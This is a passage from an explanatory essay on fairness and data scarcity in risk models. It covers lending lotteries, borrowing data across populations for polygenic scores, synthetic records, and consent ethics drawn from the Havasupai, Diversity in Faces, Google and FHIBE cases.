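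They then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of the rest. Equal precision raised minority approvals by eight percentage points, about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points, partly because better information also exposed some bad risks that lenders had been approving. The simulation estimates the benefit of better information but doesn't show how lenders could get it.

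Blattner and Nelson revised the paper in June 2021 and still attributed the problem mainly to the credit files. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about modelling. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because poor data reduced its accuracy less. The two results are partly compatible, since a better model can improve predictions for a group without closing the gap with everyone else. But the papers differ on how much information existing scores leave unused.

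Blattner and Nelson also warn of a loop in which people whom lenders reject have fewer chances to build a credit history, which makes their next score less accurate. Credit-builder loans are meant to break this loop by giving people a repayment record. The randomised study *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* found that the loans had no average effect on whether people had a credit score or how high it was. People who already had debts did worse, while those without debts did better. The loans did, however, give lenders useful information about borrowers.

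### Accepting some applicants at random

A lender can fill the gap directly by accepting some of the people it would normally reject, chosen by lottery. In the loan officer example, the lender rejected 500 of the 1,000 applicants, and 150 of those would have defaulted. If it lends to a random 10% of the 500, about 15 of those 50 borrowers will default. Counting each lottery loan as ten gives an estimated 150 defaults among the rejected applicants. Adding the 50 defaults among the applicants the officer accepted brings the total to 200, or 20% of all applicants. This estimate is correct on average even though nobody recorded the officer's reasons, because the lottery didn't depend on them.

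The lottery is expensive, though, because its loans default at a rate of 30%, compared with 10% for the officer's. Fifty lottery loans are also too few for a precise estimate. As with the hospital's false negative rate, estimating a 30% rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 cases. About 96 of 320 lottery loans would default, compared with about 32 of 320 ordinary loans.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. The random approvals therefore led to about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

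In return, Monedo could find out how well its models worked. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested models only on accepted applicants, their estimates of the AUC were off by about 0.12, and weighting did not help. Filling in the rejected applicants' outcomes at random, with probabilities from an earlier score, reduced the error to about 0.01. They needed the lottery loans to tell which estimates were accurate.

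Trying to improve the models without training them on the lottery loans helped less. The AUC was 0.798 for a model that ignored rejected applicants, 0.804 with weights, and 0.817 with the best method, which inferred outcomes for some of the applicants Monedo had rejected. The study does not show how much better a model would be if it were trained on the lottery loans.

### Who pays for the lottery?

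The lender loses money on the extra defaults and may pass the cost on to other customers. The borrowers take a risk too. Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, found that Peruvian borrowers whose credit rating fell through bad luck borrowed less for three years. Someone approved by lottery who then defaults could therefore end up worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

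On average, though, people seem to benefit from very small loans of this kind. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (2024) found that random approval improved the finances of Kenyans whom a phone-based lender would otherwise have rejected. In Nigeria, random approval raised people's well-being after three months, but offering them a larger loan made no difference (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, 2025). The first loans in Nigeria were worth about $3 to $36, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, so the result may not carry over to mortgages. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022) found that digital loans in Malawi did not harm financial well-being, but most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees.

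The risk also falls unevenly. A lottery among rejected applicants draws most from the groups the lender rejects most often, so their members get more of the extra loans and more of the defaults. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites theoretical work in which the burden of such experiments falls mainly on one group, and can even rise when the lender learns about that group and the majority together.

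Lenders can limit the cost of the lottery. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a minimum score for entering it, a cap on how often the lender uses it, and smaller trial loans. However, someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) considers experimenting only with borderline applicants. Both approaches leave people with the lowest scores no chance of acceptance, so the lender still learns nothing about them. These may be the people it most needs to learn about if it has always given most of group B low scores.

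A court could hardly release defendants at random, since some might commit crimes against other people. Researchers can sometimes use existing variation in how decisions are made instead. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, by Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, studies a British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. Lenient examiners accept some people whom strict ones would reject, and those people's repayments show how profitable borderline applicants are. The lender was biased against immigrants and older people, as measured by long-run profit. This method costs the lender nothing extra, but it provides no information about applicants whom every examiner would reject.

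## Can data borrowed from other groups, or synthetic records, replace new data?

The hospital might try to manage without new records from group B, either by learning more from other people's records or by generating artificial ones. In an earlier example, it pooled 100 of its own group B patients, who had a 20% risk, with 400 patients from another city, who had a 28% risk, and ended up with a worse estimate. Pooling did harm because it counted all 500 records equally. A more careful estimate gives the other city's figure a weight of

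own variance / (own variance + borrowed variance + d²),

where the variances are the squared standard errors of the two estimates and d is the difference between the two risks. In percentage points, that is 16 / (16 + 5 + 64), or 19%. The typical error falls from 4.0 to 3.6 points, as if the hospital had 123 patients of its own. The 400 borrowed records are therefore worth 23 new ones, and a million of them would be worth only 25. If the other city's risk were 22%, the 400 would be worth about 190.

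The hospital does not know d and could hardly estimate it from a single symptom. Geneticists can compare populations at about a million points in the genome, so they can see how closely the effects agree overall. They also have very little data on most of the world's population, which makes polygenic risk scores a good test of how much borrowed data can help.

### How researchers build a polygenic score

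A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, takes many people whose trait or disease is known and looks at one genetic variant at a time. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant. The study estimates the variant's effect, which is the average change in the trait for each extra copy. A person's score is then

score = sum over variants of (effect × number of copies).

Someone with two copies of a variant with an effect of 0.05, one copy of a variant with an effect of 0.02 and one copy of a variant with an effect of −0.03 has a score of 0.09. Real scores can include more than a million variants.

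Adding up the raw effects would count some of them twice. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium, so a harmless variant next to a harmful one also appears to have an effect. The sum would also be unreliable because most true effects are tiny compared with the noise in their estimates. The simplest remedy keeps one variant from each neighbourhood and drops those with weak evidence. Newer methods keep all the variants but shrink uncertain effects towards zero, using a reference panel of genomes to estimate which variants are inherited together. Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy by the share of the variation in a trait that it explains.

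### Why accuracy falls with genetic distance

*Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 79% of GWAS participants were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. It gives three main reasons why polygenic scores built from such data work less well for people of other descent.

A GWAS most easily detects variants that are common among its participants. The variation a variant accounts for is proportional to 2f(1 − f) times its squared effect, where f is the fraction of chromosomes that carry it. If f is 0.4 in Europeans and 0.05 in another population, the variant accounts for about five times as much variation in Europeans, even if each copy has the same effect in both. A GWAS of Europeans also misses variants that are common elsewhere but rare in Europe, such as those in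 the gene APOL1 that raise the risk of kidney failure in people of African descent.

Linkage disequilibrium also varies between populations. Most variants in a score are only markers for a nearby causal variant. A marker that has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant captures 81% of its contribution, but only 25% in a population where the correlation is 0.5.

Finally, environments differ, and the effects may also differ. If the effects in Europeans and another population have a correlation of 0.7, perfect knowledge of the European effects would explain at most 49% (0.7²) of what perfect knowledge of the other population's own effects would explain. This is the same kind of limit as the 25 records in the hospital example. Adding European participants reduces the variance of the estimates but does not remove their bias for other populations.

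In UK Biobank, Martin and colleagues tested European-derived scores on 17 traits such as height and blood counts. Accuracy was lower than in Europeans by a factor of 1.6 in Hispanic and Latino Americans, 1.7 in South Asians, 2.5 in East Asians and 4.9 in Africans. They also ran British and Japanese studies of equal size, and each population's own study predicted better for its members, so sample size can't fully explain the gap.

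Broad ancestry labels hide some of the variation in how accurate genetic scores are. Yi Ding, Bogdan Pasaniuc and colleagues trained scores for 84 traits on people in UK Biobank and applied them to more than 35,000 patients in Los Angeles, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study shows accuracy of genetically based disease predictions varies from individual-to-individual*. Accuracy declined steadily as a patient's genome became less similar to those in the training data, even among patients of European ancestry. It could differ between patients with the same ancestry label and be equal for patients with different labels.

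### Borrowing European data

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations*, developed a method called PRS-CSx that uses GWAS results from several populations at once. Suppose it combines a European and an East Asian study. It starts by assuming that the effect of variant j in population k comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

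(σ_k² / N_k) × ψ_j.

Here N_k is the size of the study and σ_k² is the variation that genes do not explain. The important term is ψ_j, which controls how far the method trusts the raw effect of variant j, and it is the same in both populations. For a variant unrelated to its neighbours, the final estimate is

ψ_j / (1 + ψ_j) × (raw effect in population k).

For example, a variant's raw effect might be 0.010 in an East Asian study of 20,000 people, with a standard error of 0.007. From that study alone, ψ_j might be 0.25, and the method would keep a fifth of the effect, or 0.002. If the variant also has a clear effect in a much larger European study, ψ_j might rise to 9, and the East Asian estimate would become 0.009. PRS-CSx thus uses the European study as evidence that the variant matters, but takes the size and direction of the effect from the East Asian study.

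For variants that do have correlated neighbours, the method applies the same idea with a separate reference panel for each population. It then calculates two scores for each person, one with the European effects and one with the East Asian effects, and combines them:

final score = w₁ × (European score) + w₂ × (East Asian score).

To choose w₁ and w₂, researchers need a validation sample of East Asian people with known genomes and traits, and another sample to test the result. Borrowing data therefore reduces the number of new records a group needs, but not to zero.

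Ruan and colleagues applied the method to 33 traits, using more than 300,000 Europeans from UK Biobank and between 71,000 and 165,000 participants in Biobank Japan. The median gains in variation explained were:

| Ancestry of the people tested | Gain over a score from European data alone | Gain over combining two separately built scores |
|---|---|---|
| European | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| East Asian | 32.9% | 8.3% |
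| African | 16.9% | 7.1% |

These are relative gains, so a score that explained 10% of the variation would explain about 13.3% after a 32.9% gain. The last column shows what the shared ψ_j adds. Most of the improvement for East Asians came simply from using Japanese data alongside European data.

Neither study in the African row included many people of African ancestry. When the researchers added PAGE, an American study of 11,000 to 50,000 mostly African American or Hispanic people, the variation explained in people of African ancestry rose by another 28.1% across the 14 traits available. That gain was about four times the gain from the shared ψ_j, even though PAGE is far smaller than UK Biobank. But PAGE alone predicted poorly for most traits. A small study that matches the target group's ancestry seems most useful when combined with a large one that doesn't.

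An independent comparison was less favourable to PRS-CSx itself. Pain (2025), in *Leveraging global genetics resources to enhance polygenic prediction across ancestrally diverse populations*, tested ten traits using data from about 297,000 Europeans, 147,000 Japanese and 13,000 Ugandans. On average, PRS-CSx did no better than the same group's simpler approach, which builds a score from each study separately and adds the scores with suitable weights. X-Wing, a more elaborate relative of PRS-CSx, took 34 hours per study and performed worst of the combined methods on the African data.

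Combining studies still improved prediction. With LDpred2, another widely used method, the combined score outperformed the single-population score by 21.8% in people of African ancestry and 14.0% in East Asians. For people of African ancestry, scores from European data alone outperformed scores from the Ugandan study alone, which was 23 times smaller. For East Asians, scores from the Japanese study did about as well as scores from a European study twice its size.

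### What new cohorts add

Two American programmes, All of Us and the Million Veteran Program, now provide much more data from people of other ancestries. In June 2026, NIH (2026) released All of Us data on more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes. Both programmes depend on people agreeing to share their genomes and medical records.

When Pain replaced the Ugandan study with the much larger one from the Million Veteran Program, combining scores remained the best approach. Researchers who lack a validation sample can estimate the weights from published GWAS results, and this was more reliable with the larger study. With one method, it reduced accuracy by 5.2% using the Ugandan data but only 2.3% using the veterans' data.

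*All of Us diversity and scale improve polygenic prediction contextually* compares borrowed and new data more directly. It describes scores for 32 traits and diseases, trained on up to 750,000 people from All of Us and UK Biobank. The more diverse data improved predictions for several traits, especially for people from under-represented groups. For some traits, however, adding UK Biobank's participants made predictions worse for people of African ancestry. For example, a score for neutrophil count, the number of a certain type of white blood cell, explained 5.5% of the variation when trained on All of Us alone and 3.5% when trained on both. Variation near the DARC gene has a large effect on neutrophil count, mainly in people of African ancestry, and averaging over mostly European data weakens the estimated effect.

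Diverse data can also mislead a model that ignores ancestry. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* compares two ways of training a height score for Latinos in the United States:

| Variation in height explained | Trained on Europeans in UK Biobank | Trained on all ancestries in UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| Score plus ancestry variables | 31.1% | 31.5% |

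Without the ancestry variables, the model probably attributed average height differences between populations to individual variants. Adding the extra people did not make the model worse once those variables were included, but it hardly improved it. This is a weak test of collecting data from the group itself, because UK Biobank recruited its participants in Britain.

Even very large studies have left a wide gap in predictive accuracy between groups. *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025) used data from up to 5.1 million people, 71.1% of them of European ancestry and 4.6% of African ancestry. Its multi-ancestry score explained 17.6% of the variation in body mass index among Europeans in UK Biobank, 16% among East Asian Americans and 2.2% among rural Ugandans. The African-ancestry share is roughly 235,000 people, so sample size alone cannot explain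 the low figure for Ugandans. Environment probably matters too, since food and work in rural Uganda differ greatly from those in the countries where most participants live.

Another body mass index score, tested in All of Us, gives some idea of when borrowing works. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* reports how many variants each ancestry group's own data revealed, a rough sign of how informative those data were, and how well the combined score then worked:

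| Ancestry | Variants found in the group's own data | Variation explained by the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| European | 5,875 | 9.9% |
| Admixed American | 312 | 7.8% |
| South Asian | 79 | 7.2% |
| East Asian | 702 | 6.5% |
| African | 945 | 2.6% |

South Asians contributed the fewest variants, but their score was almost three times as accurate as the score for people of African ancestry, who contributed 12 times as many. South Asians are genetically closer to Europeans, so they benefit more from European data. If the aim is to improve the least accurate score, recruiting more people of African ancestry seems the better choice, because they benefit least from borrowed data.

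Recent disease scores support the same conclusion, although they combine new data with new methods, so it is hard to credit the gains to either one alone. *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes* (Huerta-Chagoya, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used data that included the Million Veteran Program. The data covered 360,000 people with diabetes and 1.8 million without, 41% of them non-European, according to the study's 2025 preprint. The resulting scores beat earlier ones in all five ancestry groups, according to MGRI Blog's *Researchers Develop Genetic Risk Scores for Type 2 Diabetes*. For women of African ancestry, the best model in *Improved polygenic risk prediction models for breast cancer subtypes* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.612 for breast cancer overall, and again in outside validation. The researchers call this a marked improvement, but 0.612 is not far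 above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Developers can also borrow data on other traits instead of data from other people. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* adds genetic data on related traits to a risk score for this type of irregular heartbeat, and the estimates improved in every ancestry group. But the All of Us test data included only 198 East Asian and 90 South Asian patients with the condition, compared with 11,087 Europeans, so the size of the improvement for those two groups is very uncertain. Developers who borrow data for training still need data from people in the group to test whether the model works for them.

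### Separate models for each group

Training a separate model on each group's records means borrowing no data from other groups. In Chen and colleagues' 2018 tests, this raised the error in both groups.

In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) recommend specialised models for under-represented groups, but they train each model on everyone's records. To build a model for Black patients, for example, they add up to 19 extra copies of the records of Black patients who died, train a neural network on each version of the data, and select the version that works best on validation data. Models trained on one group's records alone did worse than the ordinary model on almost every measure, so the two studies agree about splitting the data.

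The copies helped the model find more deaths. In intensive-care data from 14,681 hospital stays, the ordinary model identified 61% of deaths overall but only 50% among Black patients. Across four poorly served groups, the specialised models raised the share of deaths identified by 6% to 38% of its original value. In cancer data, they identified 78% of the Asian patients who died within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis, up from 62%.

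It is less clear whether the models learned anything new about these groups. Copying a record five times has much the same effect as giving it a weight of five, and Afrose and colleagues got similar results when they used weights instead. Counting only the deaths in one group five times makes that group's apparent odds of death five times the true odds. The model then flags more of the group's members, including more who survive. This lowered the balanced accuracy for patients under 30.

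The choice of predictors supports this interpretation. The cancer model included race and age, so it could raise the predicted risks of one group alone, and five of the six specialised models had the highest true positive rate for their own group. The intensive-care model excluded race and age, and only three of its six specialised models had the highest rate for their own group. For Hispanic and Asian patients, the model built for Black patients correctly predicted more deaths than the model built for their own group.

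Afrose and colleagues argue that separate thresholds for each group are not enough, because they made results worse for the smallest groups. However, they chose those thresholds to balance different kinds of error, not to match the specialised models' true positive rates. A hospital that wants to predict more of the deaths in one group should first check whether lowering that group's threshold is enough, since doing so doesn't change the predicted risks.

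Training a fully separate model for each group becomes practical when every group is large. *Mitigating health inequities with machine learning* (Allery, Pineda Moncusi and colleagues, August 2026) used data from 2,423,777 people in England to predict heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events in the year after a COVID-19 infection. It compared 104 ethnicity-specific models with a model trained on everyone. In general, the separate models ranked patients about as well as the shared model and were somewhat better calibrated.

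The notable exceptions among the 19 detailed ethnic groups were African patients, for whom the AUC improved by 2.0%, and Arab patients, for whom it improved by 5.9% but varied widely (interquartile range 2% to 10%). With so many groups, a few are likely to improve by chance. Choosing predictors by machine learning, instead of using those in an established British risk tool, raised the AUC by 3.0% on average, so better predictors generally helped more than separate models.

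These results favour sharing most of a model across groups and letting a group differ only where its own data support a difference. The weighted genetic scores do this, as does a regression with a separate starting level for each group. With 1,000 records, the hospital can probably estimate a few such differences, but not a whole model for group B.

### Synthetic records

A generator is a program that learns the patterns in real records and produces similar artificial ones. Suppose that, by chance, only 15 of the hospital's 100 group B patients with a certain symptom fell ill, although their true risk is 20%. A generator trained on their records will learn a risk of about 15%, so about 1,500 of 10,000 artificial patients will fall ill. An analyst who treated these artificial patients as real would calculate a 95% interval from 14.3% to 15.7%, which excludes the true risk. The 100 real patients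 give a wider interval, from 8% to 22%, which includes it.

This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If the artificial records depend on the real patients only through the training records, they cannot contain more information about those patients than the training records do. This limit also applies to a more realistic generator, which can reproduce the 100 patients more faithfully, including whatever was unusual about them.

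A generator can add information about group B if it learns from data beyond the group B records at hand. One trained on both groups might give artificial group B patients the relation between blood pressure and illness that it found in group A. This borrows from group A with the same risk of bias as before, but the bias is harder to see because the records are labeled as group B. Another hospital could share artificial versions of its group B records when privacy rules prevent it from sharing the real ones. These would add information about patients the first hospital has never seen, although their risks might differ from those of its own patients, as they did in the other city.

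Artificial records are also useful for testing methods. Ruan and colleagues generated 100,000 African genomes from a reference panel of several hundred real ones, invented the variants' effects, and checked how well PRS-CSx recovered them. Cai and colleagues tested adaptive sampling on simulated genomes. Such experiments can show whether a method works under known conditions, but they provide no evidence about which variants cause disease in Africa.

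Afrose and colleagues' experiments give little support to the idea that artificial records might help a flexible model use the information it already has, for instance by smoothing out chance patterns. They tested the interpolation method SMOTE, ADASYN, which concentrates on patients who are hard to classify, and a method that draws new points from a gamma distribution. None substantially reduced the gaps between racial or age groups in predicting hospital deaths, and the gamma method widened some of them. In the breast cancer data, SMOTE slightly lowered the true positive rates for Hispanic and Asian patients.

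ADASYN gave the most favourable result. Of eight existing methods, it came closest to the specialised models in narrowing the racial gap in true positive rates for hospital deaths. The specialised models still produced a gap about 10% smaller, measured as the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. For the gap between age groups, copying the records of patients who died came closer to the specialised models than any of the three generators did.

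All three generators created extra records of deaths from the whole population, so most of the artificial patients would have resembled the majority. A generator aimed at one group might do better, as the targeted copies did. Andersen and colleagues' tests of SMOTE did not compare groups, so they do not show whether it would. A hospital that wants to try a newer generator should keep some real group B patients out of the generator's training data and test the risk model on them, because artificial test patients would share the generator's mistakes.

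## When is it right to ask an under-represented group for more data?

Borrowed and artificial records cannot fully replace new ones, so the hospital has to ask patients in group B for their data. Some of them may have good reasons to refuse. Asking is right if the hospital has evidence that the records will help, people can refuse without losing anything, and the group that provides the data benefits from it. If the research could harm members of the group who don't take part, the hospital needs to give the group a say as well as get the participants' consent.

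### The case for asking and the case against

The first reason to collect more data is that the model's errors fall more heavily on the under-represented group. Suppose the hospital treats 7,000 people from group A and 3,000 from group B each year, and 10% of each group fall ill. If the model misses 10% of the cases in group A and 30% in group B, it misses 90 people in group B each year. At group A's miss rate, it would miss 30. The other 60 are missed even though they did nothing to make their group scarce in the data.

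Some groups are almost absent from existing data. Indigenous people, for example, make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic studies worldwide, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members. Targeted data collection can work. In 2018, the Gender Shades study found high error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Rolf and colleagues note that companies responded by collecting more data on the groups concerned, which often raised overall accuracy as well.

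One objection to asking for more data is that a small group gives up more privacy per member. To get 2,000 records from each group, the hospital would need 29% of group A's patients but 67% of group B's. Rolf and colleagues also warn that targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its consent. The group may not benefit from the improved model, because a company can sell it to other people, or an agency can use it against the people who supplied the data. As with the loan lottery, the group that already has the worst service takes most of the risk.

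Distrust can be reasonable too. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 African American men with syphilis for some 40 years without telling them their diagnosis or treating them, as Sterling (2011) recounts in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*. The scandal helped bring about the Belmont Report (1979), a US commission's statement of principles for research on people. Its principle of justice concerns the fair sharing of research's burdens and benefits, so people can cite it both for and against asking a group for more data.

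Supporters of collection reply that not asking a group for data does not protect it if the hospital uses the model on the group's patients anyway. The hospital could stop using the model for group B, but doctors would then rely on their own judgement, which may be no more accurate. Supporters also say that payment, limits on reuse and a guaranteed benefit can make the burden fair. Opponents answer that such promises mean little if the people who gave their data cannot enforce them, so much of the dispute is about whether collectors can be trusted.

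### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people in the Grand Canyon. In 1989, some of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist they trusted at Arizona State University, to find out why diabetes was becoming more common in the tribe. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. According to Sterling, Martin reportedly told Markow that the tribe would probably not be interested in that.

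In May 1990, the tribal council authorised a study of genetic links to diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. But the consent form covered research to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Most of the people who signed it had not finished high school, and many spoke English as a second language. They believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. The university's ethics board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, but participants say nobody made this clear to them, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*.

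The researchers found no genetic link to diabetes and dropped that work in 1991 without telling the tribe. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, a tribe member, found out in 2003 at a dissertation presentation, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*. Published counts of donors range from about 100 to 400. The highest may count samples instead of people, because *Informed consent process at center of another suit* reports that the tribe's lawsuit alleged researchers took nearly 400 samples from just over 180 people.

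The university settled in 2010, before any court had decided whether the consent was valid. It paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, returned the blood and offered other help, including scholarships. It had reportedly spent $1.7 million defending itself. Some tribes still refused to work with the university afterwards.

The form's wording would have permitted the extra studies, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. A signature can therefore cover a use the signer never had in mind. The hospital could make the same mistake by relying on a form that mentions "service improvement". Patients in group B who agreed because they wanted better diagnosis would have reason to object if the hospital used their records to predict who will miss a payment.

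### Faces from Flickr and from the street

IBM's Diversity in Faces project aimed to make face recognition fairer. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compared eight existing datasets and found that in six of them, more than 80% of the faces had lighter skin. They then measured nearly a million faces, recording skin colour, the distances between features, and predicted age and gender. They used photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and acknowledged that its users were not a representative group.

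IBM used only photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a photographer's work. But a photographer cannot consent on behalf of everyone in the picture. CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* reports that Jessamyn West, a librarian, found that the dataset included her photograph of a friend's family eating ice cream with two toddlers. West said she would have felt differently if anybody had asked. *IBM Diversity in Faces* (Harvey, 2021) analysed a sample of the images and found that "party", "family" and "wedding" were among the ten most common tags.

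IBM let people opt out, but only if they knew that their pictures were in the dataset, and it offered no tool for checking. West learned about hers from a search tool that NBC News had built. She then had to email IBM and authorise it to use her Flickr identity to find the photographs. The chief executive of Creative Commons said that its licences were not a tool for protecting privacy or research ethics.

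In 2019, Google wanted to record more darker-skinned faces so that face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone would work equally well for everyone. Workers from its contractor, the recruitment firm Randstad, approached people in person and offered them $5 gift cards to play a "selfie game", according to *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019). Players followed a dot on a phone screen while the phone recorded their faces. Many later said they had not known that the papers they signed allowed this use.

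Some workers told the New York Daily News that they had orders to approach homeless people, who were unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to reporters. Accounts differ on whether the orders came from Google or from Randstad. Google suspended the project and said it was investigating whether Randstad had broken its rules on consent. A larger payment would not have solved the problem, because people who do not know they are selling something cannot judge whether the price is fair. Homeless people were also unlikely to buy the phone.

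A leaked face recognition dataset creates a danger of surveillance that a leaked table of blood pressures does not, because a face identifies a person to anyone with a camera and is very hard to change. But the medical records and credit files used in risk prediction, like holiday photographs, exist for another purpose, and people may not notice when someone reuses them. Patients also sign consent forms they have not understood, especially if they think their treatment depends on signing. And a more accurate score does not help everyone it covers. In Blattner and Nelson's simulated mortgage market, better information revealed some low-income applicants to be bad risks.

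### What a consent-based dataset costs

Sony AI tried to show that companies can collect such data properly. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, FHIBE, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers may use it to test whether image programs work equally well for different people, but not to train general AI models.

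Sony recruited people through outside companies. The invitations had to explain the project's purpose, the pay and the main risks, such as strangers using the photographs for deepfakes, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Everyone identifiable in a photograph had to sign a consent form, and Sony removed bystanders from the images. People described their own ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess, and they could decline to answer some sensitive questions. Anyone who downloads the data must agree not to identify the people in it or use it to evaluate law enforcement tools.

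Sony required pay of at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people in the photographs was 12 times that wage. Generous pay can make an offer hard to refuse, particularly for people with little money, and 71.5% of the images came from lower-middle-income economies. Participants could at least tell what they were selling, unlike the people who played the selfie game.

Sony paid about $308,500 to collect 28,703 images and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and an online platform cost another $450,000. The total comes to about $74 per published image, or $383 per person, without counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At Sony's collection cost of $10.75 an image, a million photographs would cost almost $11 million before any checks. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way on the scale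 that large AI models need. Risk models often need only thousands of records, so a hospital has a weaker excuse for not collecting more data because of the expense.

FHIBE still has gaps. All the materials were in English, and participants had to pass a short language test. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and four American states, as well as adults it considered unable to protect themselves. It aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people remained scarce, and they were among those for whom the programs tended to work worst.

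Voluntary collection can also create selective gaps, as it did in UK Biobank. If people who will fall ill agree less often than those who will stay well, the new records will understate group B's risk. Pressing people harder would undermine their consent. The hospital could instead ask those who refuse whether it may keep a few basic details, such as age group, to calculate weights.

### Forms of consent

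The main forms of consent differ in what people agree to and in what happens when researchers think of a new use:

| Form | What people agree to | What a new use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study with a stated purpose | Fresh consent from everyone |
| Broad | A wide area of future research | Usually approval from an ethics board |
| Tiered | The uses they choose from a list | Fresh consent, if the use was not on the list |
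| Dynamic | Each use as it arises, usually online | A new choice by each participant |
| Community | Uses that the group's own representatives approve, as well as the individual | Approval from those representatives |

According to *To Share or Not to Share?*, researchers often prefer broad consent, but prospective donors worry when a form does not mention a particular study. Specific consent to diabetes research would clearly have excluded the other Havasupai studies. Consent this specific would also require a hospital to contact every patient again before using its data to study a related illness.

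Dynamic consent gives people more control, but it requires them to keep answering requests. If 70% of participants answer each request, regardless of whether they answered earlier ones, only about 34% will answer three in a row. The people who stop answering may also differ from the rest, which would create another selective gap in the data. A sensible compromise is to let the hospital retrain a risk model on the same data without asking again, but to require new consent if it wants to predict a different outcome, share the data with another organisation or use the score for a different decision.

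### Harms to people who never took part

Suppose 100 of a tribe's 650 members give blood and all consent to a study of inbreeding. The findings will also reveal something about the other 550, who had no chance to refuse. The study of the Havasupai's migration contradicted the tribe's beliefs about its origins, which affected members whether or not they had given blood. Drabiak-Syed (2016) argues in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* that research ethics should recognise harms to a group, its culture and its dignity as genuine risks.

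Removing names does not prevent this kind of harm. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that research can still stigmatise a group if the samples carry its label. A developer who measures a model's accuracy for group B must keep that label, at least in the test data. If the records show a high default rate in group B, lenders may become wary of all its members, including those who refused to share their data.

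Community consent gives the group a way to refuse. In 2002, the Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research. A refusal like this can leave the group under-represented in the data, and some members may disagree with it. But a researcher who recruits those members anyway exposes everyone else in the group to the risks the community rejected. Community approval should never replace individual consent, because a leader could then volunteer people who don't want to take part.

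It is harder to know who could approve research on behalf of "Hispanic patients" or "people with thin credit files". Sterling suggests that a community leader can be the head of a tribe or church, or an informal spokesperson. An informal spokesperson can warn a hospital about likely harms, but has a much weaker claim to consent for others than an elected council. For such groups, a hospital could recruit a panel of patients with different views and publish its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice.

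### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

Sony lets people withdraw from FHIBE at any time and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag describe provisions for handling requests within 30 days. After checking the person's identity, Sony publishes a new version without their images and emails everyone who has downloaded the dataset, telling them to delete the old one. It keeps a list of users for this purpose, whereas a freely copied dataset would be almost impossible to recall.

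Participants had to accept that withdrawing would not affect publications, software or algorithms that other people had already derived from the images. The same problem arises with any trained model, because its parameters depend on all the training records together. Deleting one person's record from the hospital's database leaves the model unchanged, and the surest way to remove that person's influence is to retrain the model without their record.

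Retraining a logistic regression on 10,000 records takes seconds, so the hospital could easily do it every month. Retraining a large neural network after each withdrawal may be impractical. Developers can instead divide the records into 20 parts, train a model on each part and combine the predictions. When someone withdraws, developers need to retrain only the model that used that person's record. But each model would learn from only about 50 of group B's 1,000 records, a serious drawback when data on the group is already scarce.

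A consent form should therefore explain which copies the hospital can delete, when it will next retrain the model, and that withdrawing cannot reverse decisions the hospital has already made with the model's help.

### The San Code and the CARE principles

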